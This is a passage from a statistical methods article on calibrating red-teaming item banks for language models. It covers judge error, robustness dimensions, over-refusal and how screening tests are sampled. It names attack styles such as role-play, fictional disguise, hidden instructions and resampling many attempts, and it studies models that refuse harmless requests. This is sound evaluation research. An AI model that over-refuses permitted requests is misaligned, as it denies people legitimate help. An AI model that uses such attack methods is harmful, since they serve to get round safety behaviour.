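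The counting rule also changes the items' difficulties, and by different amounts. If a model resists one attempt with probability P, it resists K independent attempts with probability P^K. To have an even chance of resisting 50 attempts, it needs a P of 98.6%, which requires a robustness 4.3/a logits above the item's single-attempt difficulty, where a is the item's discrimination. An item with a discrimination of 1 therefore becomes 4.3 logits harder and an item with a discrimination of 2 becomes 2.1 logits harder, so adding a constant to every difficulty can't convert the single-attempt scale into the 50-attempt scale.

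A bank needs the same counting rule for every response, and scoring each attempt separately is the most flexible. A tester can then estimate the best-of-K rate from the stored attempts if K is no larger than the number of attempts. Forty attempts are too few to estimate a best-of-392 rate, because an attack with a 1% chance of success will fail all 40 about two-thirds of the time.

### How a judge's errors reach the scale

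Two numbers describe a judge's errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe replies that it flags by mistake. If α is the true attack success rate, the average observed rate is:

observed rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Suppose two models both have a true failure rate of 0.10, and the judge detects 90% of the real failures of each. It wrongly flags 2% of the first model's safe replies and 10% of the second's, perhaps because the second model often follows a refusal with a long explanation of the danger. The observed failure rates are then 0.108 and 0.18. In log-odds of resisting, these are 2.11 and 1.52, so the second model looks about 0.6 logits less robust than the first, although the two are equally robust. On a panel with models as closely spaced as those in Wang and colleagues' panel, an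 error this large could move a model a couple of places in the ranking.

Collecting more responses makes the false gap more misleading. With 100 responses per model, the gap is about 1.4 standard errors, which a careful tester would ignore. With 1,000, it is about 4.5 standard errors and looks like a firm finding.

A judge that is equally accurate on two models can still make their attack success rates look different. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both models have a true rate of 0.5 and the judge correctly classifies 80% of each model's replies. The observed rates are 0.46 and 0.60 because most of the judge's errors on the first model are missed successful attacks, while most of its errors on the second are false alarms.

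False alarms distort results most for the most robust models. With a true rate of 0.01 and an FPR of 0.02, more than two-thirds of the recorded failures are false. The distortion grows when only the best of many attempts counts. If the judge's errors are independent, an FPR of 0.02 gives it a 64% chance of flagging at least one of 50 safe replies, so a model that never fails could have a measured best-of-50 attack success rate of 64%. Some of the 83% in the resampling experiment may be false alarms of this kind.

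To see what happens to an item, it helps to rewrite the formula in terms of resisting:

P(scored as resisting) = (1 − TPR) + (TPR − FPR) × P

This is the usual curve with a floor of 1 − TPR and a ceiling of 1 − FPR, the same shape as the 4PL model. A judge that misses many failures raises the floor. With a TPR of 0.9, even a model that always gives in will pass 10% of the time. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suspected this kind of floor on HarmBench.

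A 2PL fit has no floor or ceiling, so judge error tends to lower its discrimination estimates. Judge error also reduces the information in each response. Youden's J, defined as TPR − FPR, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. A judge that is wrong 20% of the time in each direction has a J of 0.6, so a response to an item at the model's own level carries 36% (J²) of the information it would carry with a perfect judge.

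The judge's errors bias different estimates depending on where they occur. If the judge misses successes by one kind of attack, those attacks will look easier to resist than they are. If it misjudges responses because of one model's style, the estimate of that model's robustness will be wrong. If it misjudges one developer's models only on certain attacks, those items will seem to work differently for that developer's models even when all the models behave the same way.

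### How wrong judges are in practice

In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight language models sort the same replies into refusal, evasion, compliance and gibberish, using the same written criteria. The first set contained 900 replies by Qwen2.5-7B to 100 harmful requests, each disguised in nine ways. The share of replies labelled compliant ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%, depending on which model judged them.

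The judge Llama 3.1 8B classified none of a second set of 900 replies, from Gemma 3 12B, as compliant. It still agreed with the study's reference judge on 78% of them, because most were obvious refusals. A high overall agreement rate is therefore poor evidence that a judge can recognise successful attacks.

The small judges' errors also depended on the type of attack. In the first set, the reference judge found 26 compliant replies to requests disguised as fiction. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B marked none of them as compliant, while gpt-oss-20b marked all 26. If Llama or Gemma had scored an item bank, models would have appeared almost never to comply with its fiction items.

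Leaving out the three small judges narrowed the spread considerably, but the highest compliance rate was still 1.7 to 2.8 times the lowest across four sets of replies. The reference judge can't be treated as ground truth either, since it put compliance in a sample of the first set at 16.5%, while human annotators put it at about 27%.

Other judges err in the opposite direction. *SARSteer* (2025), which presents a way to make audio-language models refuse harmful requests, includes a human check of 500 judge scores. The judge had wrongly flagged 43 responses as harmful and missed only three that were. In all 43 cases, the model had refused and then added harmless text on the subject, such as advice on prevention. This judge would make a model trained to refuse helpfully look less robust than it is.

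A judge's error rates can vary greatly between models. *MultiBreak* (2026) measures agreement between the judge Llama Guard and human scores using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.83 on replies from Llama 3.1 8B but only 0.12 on replies from Qwen3-8B. Changing the judge can also reverse the ranking of two models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

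The worst figures come from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compares four automated judges with 6,642 human labels and finds that their average accuracy is only slightly above chance. However, the human labellers saw only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This excludes the many plain refusals that judges get right, so the result applies to difficult cases and not to a typical test. The study is more convincing on how false alarms accumulate over repeated attempts. In one comparison, an attack that samples many slightly altered copies of a prompt looked the strongest, but it ranked as the weakest once the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of its flagged replies that were really harmful.

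Scores can also change when a tester repeats the test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' figure of 2.8% for Do-Not-Answer comes from a test judged by a trained classifier. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of truthfulness, repeated tests of the typical endpoint (the hosted service through which testers reach a model) gave different scores on 25% of items. The TruthfulQA judge compares each answer with reference answers and applies a cut-off, so a small change in wording can flip the score.

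Some of that 25% comes from variation in the models' answers and the providers' routing rather than from the judge. If all of it came from random flips of a stable result, each score would have about a 15% chance of being wrong, and a response to an item at the model's level would give half as much information.

### Prompts that aren't harmful

A judge may correctly decide that a model complied, yet the response may be wrongly scored as a successful attack because the request was acceptable. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten prompts that Chu's team had put under political activities with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. They found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two prompts that clearly broke no rule. Many of the prompts only ask whether the model can do something, without giving the details it would need to do it. The adult content category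 includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps. In some of Chu's categories, single-attempt success rates on plain prompts reached 80% to 94%, which also suggests that many of the requests were harmless.

A harmless prompt mislabeled as harmful looks like a very hard item in a bank, because most sensible models answer it and are scored as failing. A designer looking for hard items will tend to pick it, and the resulting test will give higher scores to models that over-refuse.

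Statistics can find some bad labels. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for items where stronger models are more likely to disagree with the official answer. They fitted each item twice, with the ceiling of the 4PL curve fixed first at 1 and then at 0, and flagged the items that the second curve fitted better. Using 114 models and seven benchmarks, they found that 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had wrong labels, according to a reference that another language model compiled.

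Those benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions and comparisons between answers, where stronger models are usually right. The method may work less well on attacks. An over-refusing model scores as highly robust and also refuses harmless prompts, so the responses to a harmless prompt can look normal. People therefore need to read the prompts before calibration. They will not always agree. For example, Stanford AIMS Lab calls a request for talking points for a political speech benign, while Chouldechova and colleagues rate the same prompt borderline. A clearly harmless prompt can stay in the bank as an over-refusal item if answering it is scored as correct.

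### Checking and correcting the scores

The easiest check is to count how often each judge uses each label, which requires no human labels. Bin Safi points out that a judge that labels 180 of 900 replies as evasions and none as compliance needs a closer look. The scoring criteria also need to specify in advance how to label awkward cases. For example, some models asked how to steal card data explain how to protect it instead. Counting such replies as evasions rather than refusals raised one judge's non-refusal rate by 8.9 percentage points, which would matter a great deal for an item bank that scored anything short of a refusal as a failure.

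Measuring a judge's TPR and FPR takes human labels, and Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting judge performance separately for each model and attack method. With 20 models and five attack types, checking 100 replies for each combination would take 10,000 labels. Even then, if a model fails 10% of the time, 100 randomly chosen replies would contain about 90 safe ones, enough for a rough estimate of the FPR, but only about ten failures for estimating the TPR.

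With those error rates, a tester can solve the earlier formula for the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction of this kind, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

corrected rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the worked example, this correction gives 0.10 for both models. But if the tester measures the judge's error rates only on the first model and reuses them for the second, the second model's corrected rate is 0.18, and the false gap between the models is slightly larger than before the correction. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a worse case on a set of biology questions. One judge had a J of 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. Using the same correction for both reversed the sign of the estimated difference between the models, and the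 confidence interval excluded the true difference. Fiedler advises checking J for each model before trusting any correction.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) avoids estimating the TPR and FPR. The judge scores a large number of replies, N, and people also score a small random sample, n. The tester then adjusts the judge's average by the average difference between the human and judge scores in the sample:

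PPI estimate = (mean judge score over N) + (mean of human score − judge score over n)

standard error = √(variance of judge scores / N + variance of (human − judge) / n)

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show that this estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, provided the human-scored sample is random. They also show that in large samples it has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's scores a weight, λ, which is close to zero if the judge is useless:

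PPI++ estimate = (mean human score over n) + λ × (mean judge score over N − mean judge score over n)

The table applies their formulas to the two models in the worked example. It assumes that the judge alone scores 1,000 replies from each model, and that people and the judge both score another 200.

| Method | Standard error, first model (FPR 0.02) | Standard error, second model (FPR 0.10) |
|---|---|---|
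| Human scores only | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.017 | 0.031 |
| PPI | 0.015 | 0.025 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 0.013 | 0.017 |

For the second model, plain PPI is less precise than using the human labels alone, because the judge's false alarms are about as common as real failures. PPI++ still helps, but its estimate with 200 human labels is only as precise as one from about 300 human labels alone. For the first model, the equivalent is about 500 labels.

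*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets a minimum of 15 human-labelled items, after earlier work found that PPI could do worse than classical methods with very few labels. That minimum seems too low for attacks that rarely succeed. At a true success rate of 10%, 15 items would typically include only one or two successful attacks.

PPI also leaves the items' difficulties wrong, because it corrects a model's average but not the individual 1s and 0s used to estimate them. To correct the difficulties, a tester has to account for the judge's errors during calibration, for example by fixing each curve's floor and ceiling at values estimated from human labels.

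Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, propose another method, the many-facet Rasch model, which gives each judge a severity. For scores of pass or fail, it amounts to:

log-odds of passing = robustness − difficulty − severity

This makes results from strict and lenient judges comparable if the judges score some of the same responses. If one judge scores everything, its severity can't be separated from the difficulty of the items. Using a single severity for each judge also assumes that the judge is equally strict with every model, and that assumption failed in the worked example.

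Katoch and colleagues add a term for favouritism to their model for pairwise comparisons. They estimate that GPT-4 favoured models from its own developer by 0.41 logits on MT-Bench, a test of chat quality. They give no confidence interval and did not test the method on attacks. Adding more judges cannot replace human labels, because in *A Coin Flip for Safety* the judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong on some types of request.

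Testers should keep the judge's version fixed, whatever correction they use. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, compared five pairs of judge versions and found that severity differed significantly in every pair, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. One provider also restricted access to a judge during the study. Testers who expect to keep using a bank after its judge becomes unavailable should therefore store the full replies as well as the scores, so that a new judge can score the old replies before it scores replies from new models.

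Storing repeated attempts helps separate random variation from stable results, but it doesn't reveal a judge's consistent errors. If a model refuses in the same style 40 times and the judge mistakes each refusal for compliance, the bank will record 40 successful attacks, and the estimated success rate will be precise but wrong.

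## Do all the attacks measure the same kind of robustness?

Scoring a model with a single θ assumes that nothing else about the model affects how it responds to the attacks. Once a tester knows θ, the model's response to one attack should therefore not help predict its response to another. The calibration formulas and the standard error both rely on this independence assumption.

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI systems systematically violate this assumption. Theories of testing were developed for people, whose errors are roughly random, but a language model's errors often shift together when the phrasing of the prompt, the sampling settings or the surrounding conversation changes.

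In an invented example of what can go wrong, model A has a robustness of 2 against direct requests and 0 against disguised ones, and model B has the reverse. Every item has a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 1, so each model resists 73% of one kind of attack and 27% of the other. The table shows the single θ that a tester would typically estimate for each model from each of three different 40-item tests. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.3.

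| Test | Estimate for model A | Estimate for model B |
|---|---|---|
| 30 direct, 10 disguised | 1.47 | 0.53 |
| 20 direct, 20 disguised | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 direct, 30 disguised | 0.53 | 1.47 |

Neither model changes, but the mix of items determines which one looks more robust.

### Robustness in several dimensions

The multidimensional 2PL model gives each language model several robustness values and each item a discrimination for each of them:

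P(resist) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … + a_Kθ_K + d)))

K is the number of dimensions. The intercept d sets how easy the item is, and with one dimension it equals −ab. Strength in one dimension can make up for weakness in another. For example, if an item has a₁ = a₂ = 1 and d = −2, models at (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all have a 50% chance of resisting it.

Analysts can fit this model in two ways. In an exploratory fit, every item may depend on every dimension, and analysts estimate the dimensions from the responses alone. Rotating the axes leaves the probabilities unchanged, so analysts have to decide afterwards what the dimensions mean, if anything. In a confirmatory fit, they decide beforehand which items depend on which dimension and set the other discriminations to zero.

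### What eight safety benchmarks have in common

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for dimensions across the eight benchmarks they had calibrated. They fitted a separate 2PL model to each benchmark, which gave every language model eight estimates. They then ran a factor analysis on the 134 language models that had a valid score on every item, to look for a smaller number of traits that would reproduce the correlations between the eight estimates.

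One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The table shows the three-factor solution and the kind of judge that scored each group of benchmarks.

| Factor | Benchmarks | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, and OR-Bench-Hard at the opposite end | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity score and a trained classifier |
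| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | String matching |

The criteria for choosing the number of factors disagree. The comparative fit index, which should exceed 0.95, was 0.88 with two factors and 0.97 with three. Parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it is larger than the corresponding factor in random data, kept three factors in one version and two in another. A second measure of fit never reached its conventional threshold.

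As a check, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the multidimensional model directly to 5,055 items. They scored each fit by the log probability it gave to the responses of models left out of the fitting. Adding a second dimension improved this score by 14,718, a third by 6,794 and a fourth by 2,286. The BIC was lowest with two dimensions. They conclude that there are at least two dimensions and that the case for a third is weaker.

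The names of the factors need more caution than their number, because the three groups of benchmarks match three groups of judges exactly. AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer both consist of harmful requests, so by content they belong with HarmBench. Instead, AdvBench is grouped with the only other benchmark scored by string matching, and Do-Not-Answer belongs to a factor that has almost no correlation (0.01) with refusal strictness. Even if the models had only one kind of robustness, such groups could appear if the judges made different errors depending on a model's style. Fitting the items directly doesn't remove this problem, since it uses the same scores. Rescoring all the replies with one judge would help to show whether the groups come from the judges or from different kinds of robustness.

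### Why a model that refuses everything looks robust

OR-Bench-Hard contains harmless requests that look harmful, and a model scores 1 for answering one. Estimates on it correlated at −0.67 to −0.77 with estimates on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. Models that refused more of the harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones. Differences between kinds of judge can't explain the opposition within the first factor, because language models judged all four of its benchmarks.

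To see why attacks alone can't reveal this over-refusal, suppose two traits, general caution and an ability to recognise harm (discernment), determine a model's refusals:

log-odds of refusing an attack = caution + discernment

log-odds of refusing a harmless request = caution − discernment

Suppose two models both refuse 95% of attacks, which is 2.94 in log-odds. The first also refuses 50% of harmless requests (log-odds of 0) and the second refuses 5% (−2.94). A model's caution is the average of its two log-odds, and its discernment is half the difference between them. The first model therefore has a caution of 1.47 and a discernment of 1.47, while the second has a caution of 0 and a discernment of 2.94. The second has twice the discernment, or ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but the two models score the same on attacks because attacks measure only the sum of the two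 traits. A model that refused every request would get the highest possible score.

However, more cautious models aren't always more resistant to attacks. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both kinds of error in 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation between them (−0.032). The table gives some of their results on OR-Bench.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests that drew an unsafe response |
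|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Airavata refused two-fifths of the harmless requests and gave unsafe responses to more than a tenth of the harmful ones. Qwen did well on both kinds of request.

Chance is unlikely to explain the disagreement with Fonseca Rivera and colleagues. With 21 models, a correlation of −0.032 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.46 to 0.41, which excludes −0.67. One likely reason is that the studies scored responses differently. Al Hasan and Biswas counted only unsafe content as a failure, so a harmless answer to a harmful request counted as safe. The harm benchmarks in the other study generally reward refusal itself, which ties their scores more closely to caution. The two studies also used different models, and when raw error rates are near zero,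 a few bad performers can strongly influence the correlation. A tester therefore can't predict a model's over-refusal from its refusals of attacks, or correct for it with a standard adjustment, so the bank has to measure it.

### Averages of scores that pull in opposite directions

Averaging opposing benchmarks can also make the resulting model ranking harder to reproduce with a small set of items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, each scored so that the response its makers wanted counted as 1. They then tested whether 25 adaptively chosen items could reproduce this average's ranking of models held out of the calibration. The rank correlation was 0.79, but it rose to 0.96 when they reversed the scoring of OR-Bench-Hard so that refusing harmless requests raised the score.

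HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, but they correlate with OR-Bench-Hard at −0.67 and −0.77. The mean of the three correlations is −0.18, so averaging the benchmarks' scores cancels much of their common signal. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores makes all three correlations positive and raises their mean to 0.78. Across seven such composites, those whose benchmarks agreed more were also easier to reproduce from a few items, with a rank correlation of 0.93.

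The reversed composite measures refusal strictness well but safety badly, because a model that refused every request, harmful or harmless, would score highest. The original average penalised over-refusal, but it hid how often a model made each type of error. Reproducing a composite accurately with a short test is therefore no evidence that the composite is worth measuring. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting distinct abilities separately and justifying the weights in any average.

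### Is even one benchmark one-dimensional?

Eight benchmarks written for different purposes might measure different things. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) asked whether even a single benchmark measures one trait, using results from HELM Safety, Stanford's public leaderboard. Four of its datasets could plausibly measure a tendency to refuse harmful requests, but models passed 92% to 94% of the items in three of them, which left too little variation to analyse.

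The fourth was HarmBench, with 81 models and 398 usable items. Two language models had judged each reply, and Stewart and colleagues counted it as a pass only if both gave it a perfect score. Of the items, 199 are standard and ask directly for something harmful, 99 are contextual and place the request in a longer scenario, and 100 are copyright items that ask for protected text.

They hid a fifth of the responses, fitted various models to the rest, and used those models to predict the hidden responses, repeating this with five random splits. Their main measure was log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the fitted model gave to the actual result. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.693.

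| Fit | Dimensions | Log-loss on hidden responses |
|---|---|---|
| 2PL | 1 | 0.470 |
| Rasch | 1 | 0.330 |
| 3PL | 1 | 0.322 |
| 2PL, exploratory | 3 | 0.284 |
| Rasch, one dimension per item type | 3 | 0.263 |
| 2PL, one dimension per item type | 3 | 0.258 |
| 2PL, one dimension per subject | 7 | 0.255 |

The best one-dimensional fit had a log-loss of 0.322, and separating the three item types reduced it to 0.258. This means the typical probability (geometric mean) given to the actual result rose from 72% to 77%. The three-dimensional fit had a lower log-loss on all five splits. A fit that divided the items into seven subjects, such as cybercrime and misinformation, predicted only slightly better and used more parameters.

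The 0.470 in the first row probably comes from a failed fit. The 2PL model includes the Rasch model as a special case, so it should match the training responses at least as well, but the reported AIC values imply that it matched them much worse. Comparing this 2PL fit with the three-dimensional fit would greatly exaggerate the benefit of extra dimensions. Comparing the two Rasch fits is fairer, and the improvement there, from 0.330 to 0.263, is about the same as in the main result.

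Much of the separation seems to come from the copyright items. Robustness on standard and contextual items correlated at 0.785, while robustness on copyright items correlated with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues point out that reproducing protected text depends mostly on what a model memorised in training, and a model can't output the lyrics of a song it never memorised.

They therefore removed the copyright items and compared one dimension with two. The second dimension still helped on every split, but log-loss fell only from 0.293 to 0.278. The comparison also relies on a one-dimensional 2PL fit, the kind that went wrong on the full set. There is strong evidence for putting copyright items on their own scale, but only modest evidence for separating direct requests from those embedded in a scenario.

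### Items that work differently for different developers

A second way to test whether the attacks share a single scale is to look for differential item functioning. An item functions differently for two groups of models if equally robust models have different chances of resisting it depending on their group. A difference in the groups' average robustness doesn't count as differential item functioning.

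Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. They sorted the models into three bands by estimated robustness and calculated the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio for each item:

odds ratio = sum over bands of (A × D / N) / sum over bands of (B × C / N)

A and B are the numbers of OpenAI models in the band that pass and fail the item, C and D are the same for Anthropic models, and N is the total. If six of seven OpenAI models in a band pass and two of four Anthropic models do, that band alone gives a ratio of 6. A ratio of 1 means no difference. To set a cutoff, they simulated 5,000 response matrices in which the developer had no effect and recorded the most extreme ratio in each. They flagged a real item only if its ratio was more extreme than 95% of those recorded ratios.

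Matching models on a single score for all of HarmBench led to 13 items being flagged as possibly biased. Only one flag remained when models were matched separately on standard, contextual and copyright items. A single score can produce such flags because it mixes abilities. If one developer's models are better on copyright items and another's on contextual ones, models with equal totals will differ on both types, and individual items will look biased.

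Stewart and colleagues warn that the drop doesn't prove this explanation. The estimate of contextual robustness comes from the same contextual items being tested, so it can hide a real difference between developers. The cutoff is also very strict for such small groups. With a looser cutoff, which should flag about 20 of the 398 items (5%) by chance, they flagged 94 items using the single score and 50 using the three separate scores. Separating the types therefore removed many of the apparent differences, but probably not all. When they compared closed with open models, they found no items above the strict cutoff, even though closed models passed 78% of items on average and open models 51%.

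Translation can have a much larger effect. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* reports that 48% of items in a mathematics benchmark functioned differently in other languages than in English, with an average shift in difficulty of 1.14 logits. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, studied the same problem with 315 harmful prompts in ten languages. Their formula gives each language a general difficulty, γ, and each prompt an extra difficulty in that language, τ:

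log-odds of a safe response = a × [(θ + δ) − (b + γ + τ)]

The remaining term, δ, is how much more or less robust a particular model is in that language than in English. Because a change in one of these terms could offset a change in another, Zhang and colleagues used 40 prompts that behaved similarly in all ten languages as anchors and kept τ close to zero for them.

Some of the largest values of τ came from translation errors. In one case, a request about hot-wiring a car had become one about warming it. But translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ overall, and good translations could also differ in difficulty. Of the 61 model configurations tested, 22 failed most often in English, including all 16 of xAI's Grok configurations. A translated attack therefore needs to be calibrated as a new item, because adding a constant to its English difficulty isn't enough.

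### The case for a single scale

Zhang and colleagues also provide the best direct evidence for a single dimension. In a factor analysis of their prompts, which cover 18 kinds of harm, the first factor was 7.37 times as large as the second, well above the conventional minimum of 3. Models that refused one kind of harmful request generally refused the others. On XSafety, a second multilingual benchmark, the ratio was 3.31, which they call borderline.

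This result is compatible with Stewart and colleagues' findings. The 18 kinds of harm differ in subject, and HarmBench's subjects other than copyright were also closely related, with correlations often between 0.65 and 0.85. A model may well have one general level of robustness across subjects but respond differently to different techniques, such as a direct request and a long fictional scenario. The evidence is also limited because the 61 configurations came from only 16 underlying models, most of them run at several levels of randomness.

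Spagliardi and colleagues found that a one-dimensional 2PL model ranked language models in almost the same order as their raw safety scores, with rank correlations of 0.97 or higher on all six benchmarks. This sounds like strong support for a single scale, but the method almost guarantees it. The maximum-likelihood estimate of θ is the value that satisfies:

sum of (a × x) = sum of (a × P(θ))

Here x is 1 for each item that the language model resists and 0 for each that it fails. The right-hand side rises with θ, so a language model with a larger weighted total on the left always gets a higher estimate. In the Rasch model all the weights are equal, so θ ranks language models in the same order as the number of items they resisted. That would be true even if half the items tested refusal and the other half tested spelling. The 2PL model's weights are unequal, but over hundreds of items they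 rarely change the order much. The prior that Spagliardi and colleagues added to their estimates doesn't affect this argument.

Their finding shows that calibration preserves the ranking people already use. But they fitted each benchmark separately, so it doesn't show whether different benchmarks share a scale, and they acknowledge that safety may not be a single trait. For example, a model might resist direct requests but be vulnerable to instructions hidden in a document.

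High agreement between two rankings overall can also hide disagreement about models with similar scores. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) rescored models on five benchmarks of general ability, not safety. They used only the half of the items that functioned most similarly across model families, while preserving the mix of subjects and difficulty. The new rankings had Kendall correlations of 0.90 to 0.95 with the old ones, and only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs from different families changed order.

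But among pairs of models whose original scores were within one percentage point, 31% to 47% changed order on four of the five benchmarks. Random subsets of the same size typically reversed 11% to 25% of these pairs, so the shorter test explains only part of the reversals. On the fifth benchmark, the two rates were about the same. Buyers choosing between two leading models and developers comparing two versions of one model are usually comparing close pairs. A high correlation across a panel of very weak to very strong models gives little assurance about such comparisons.

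### Models with the same total and different weaknesses

Instead of specifying a few dimensions, analysts can give each model and each item a position on a map. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, used this approach on 1,348 models and 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. Their formula extends the Rasch model with a distance:

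log-odds of a correct answer = model's overall level + item's easiness − distance between model and item

A model does better than its overall level suggests on items near it and worse on items far away. Versions of Phi and DeepSeek differed by only 14 correct answers in total, but on 2,158 items one was right and the other wrong. Some of these disagreements would happen by chance even on a perfect single scale. Predictions of hidden responses in a separate group of 100 models provide better evidence. Adding the distances between models and items reduced log-loss from 0.354 to 0.332, even after the formula had accounted for each model's results on each task and correct answer.

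The map also showed a pattern resembling over-refusal. On a yes-or-no logic task, one model got all 122 "yes" items right and all 128 "no" items wrong. Another did the reverse. Both scored close to 50% overall, which doesn't reveal the pattern. A test made only of "yes" items would have given the first model a perfect score, just as a test made only of attacks rewards a model that always refuses.

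Luo and colleagues then estimated how much of each model's score came from which answers happened to be correct, and removed that part. Phi fell from 396th to 814th place and DeepSeek rose from 344th to 97th. But an adjusted ranking isn't necessarily more accurate. In a separate experiment with 17 models, agreement with a ranking based on the full text of the answers fell from 0.98 to 0.88 after a similar adjustment. The map is therefore more useful for seeing how two models differ than for deciding which is better.

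Safety benchmarks show the same kind of disagreement, though Luo and colleagues did not study attacks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found 41 pairs of models that a 40-item test couldn't separate on any of their eight benchmarks. The typical pair still had different results on 1,052 of about 5,000 items.

### Which scales a bank needs

Testers should follow Wang's team and use a separate scale for each broad kind of attack, unless the responses show that two kinds can share one. To check whether separate scales are worthwhile, they can hide some responses and see whether separate scales predict them better than a shared one, as Stewart and colleagues did. They should also use the same judge for every category, or they may mistake differences between judges for differences in robustness.

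Four separate scales need about four times as many responses as one to reach the same standard error on each. A multidimensional fit can reduce the number needed because results on one scale help to estimate the others. At a correlation of 0.785, knowing a model's robustness to direct requests exactly would remove about 62% of the uncertainty about its robustness to contextual ones. But an exploratory fit to a large bank has many parameters. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' largest fit had about 25,000, estimated from only 134 models. A confirmatory fit with a few categories chosen in advance is more realistic for most panels.

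The harmless items need their own scale, and the bank's users should see that score next to the robustness scores rather than averaged into them. It would also help to write some of the harmless items in the same style as the attacks. If a model refuses a harmless request because it is written as a story, at least part of the model's apparent robustness to fictional attacks comes from refusing fiction.

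## How is a broad screening test drawn from the bank?

Testers use a broad screening test to find the categories in which a model needs closer testing. They draw the test according to the bank's test specification. Stanford AIMS Lab describes it as a uniform draw across categories.

### Writing the specification

A specification starts with the categories of attack. *AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) draws its categories from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies, and arranges them in four tiers of 4, 16, 45 and 314 categories, from broadest to narrowest. It also compares three earlier benchmarks with the 45 categories in the third tier. The most comprehensive covered 32, and HarmBench covered 12. None of the three covered automated decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, so a screening test drawn from them could not find a weakness there.

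AIR-Bench's categories are subjects of harm, but a red-teaming bank also needs to cover different techniques. Crossing 45 subjects with five techniques gives 225 combinations.

The specification then sets a minimum number of items for each category. *CoEval* (2026) describes a system for generating custom benchmarks, which calculates this minimum by dividing the total number of items by the number of combinations and rounding down. With 225 combinations, the minimum is four for 1,000 items and zero for 200. The system also reports how many items each combination received. A bank needs a similar report after calibration, because dropping uninformative items can leave a category below its minimum.

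Rewordings shouldn't count as separate items towards that minimum. AIR-Bench has about 18 prompts per narrow category, but Zeng's team wrote only 5 to 10 base prompts for each category. They then reworded each base prompt twice, once in an uncommon dialect and once as a request endorsed by an authority, so 18 prompts contain only about six different requests.

Testers also need a target spread of difficulty within each category. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) sorts the items of a whole benchmark by their Rasch difficulty, divides them into equal groups, and takes the item closest to the median of each group. Using the same procedure with three groups within a category would give an easy, a medium and a hard item.

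Finally, the specification includes a rule for scoring responses. AIR-Bench's judge gives 0 for a reply that gives harmful help, 0.5 for an ambiguous reply that doesn't clearly refuse, and 1 for a refusal. Spagliardi and colleagues counted any score below 1 as unsafe.

### Drawing over items or over categories

If testers draw at random from the whole bank, large categories dominate the test. *Consistent and Distinctive* (2026) warns that an overrepresented domain biases a benchmark in this way. Small categories may receive no items. A random draw of 314 items from AIR-Bench would miss more than a third of its 314 categories. Testers could cover every category with the same number of items by drawing one from each.

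The table shows an invented bank of 1,000 items and two ways of drawing 150 of them. The failures come from the equal draw.

| Category | Items in bank | Expected number in a random draw | Number in an equal draw | Failures in the equal draw | Share of expected requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 700 | 105 | 50 | 1 (2%) | 90% |
| Role-play | 200 | 30 | 50 | 5 (10%) | 8% |
| Hidden instructions | 100 | 15 | 50 | 15 (30%) | 2% |

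The model failed 21 of the 150 items, or 14%. That figure gives every category the same weight, which may not match any real use of the model. To estimate the failure rate for a stated mix of requests, testers weight each category by its share of that mix:

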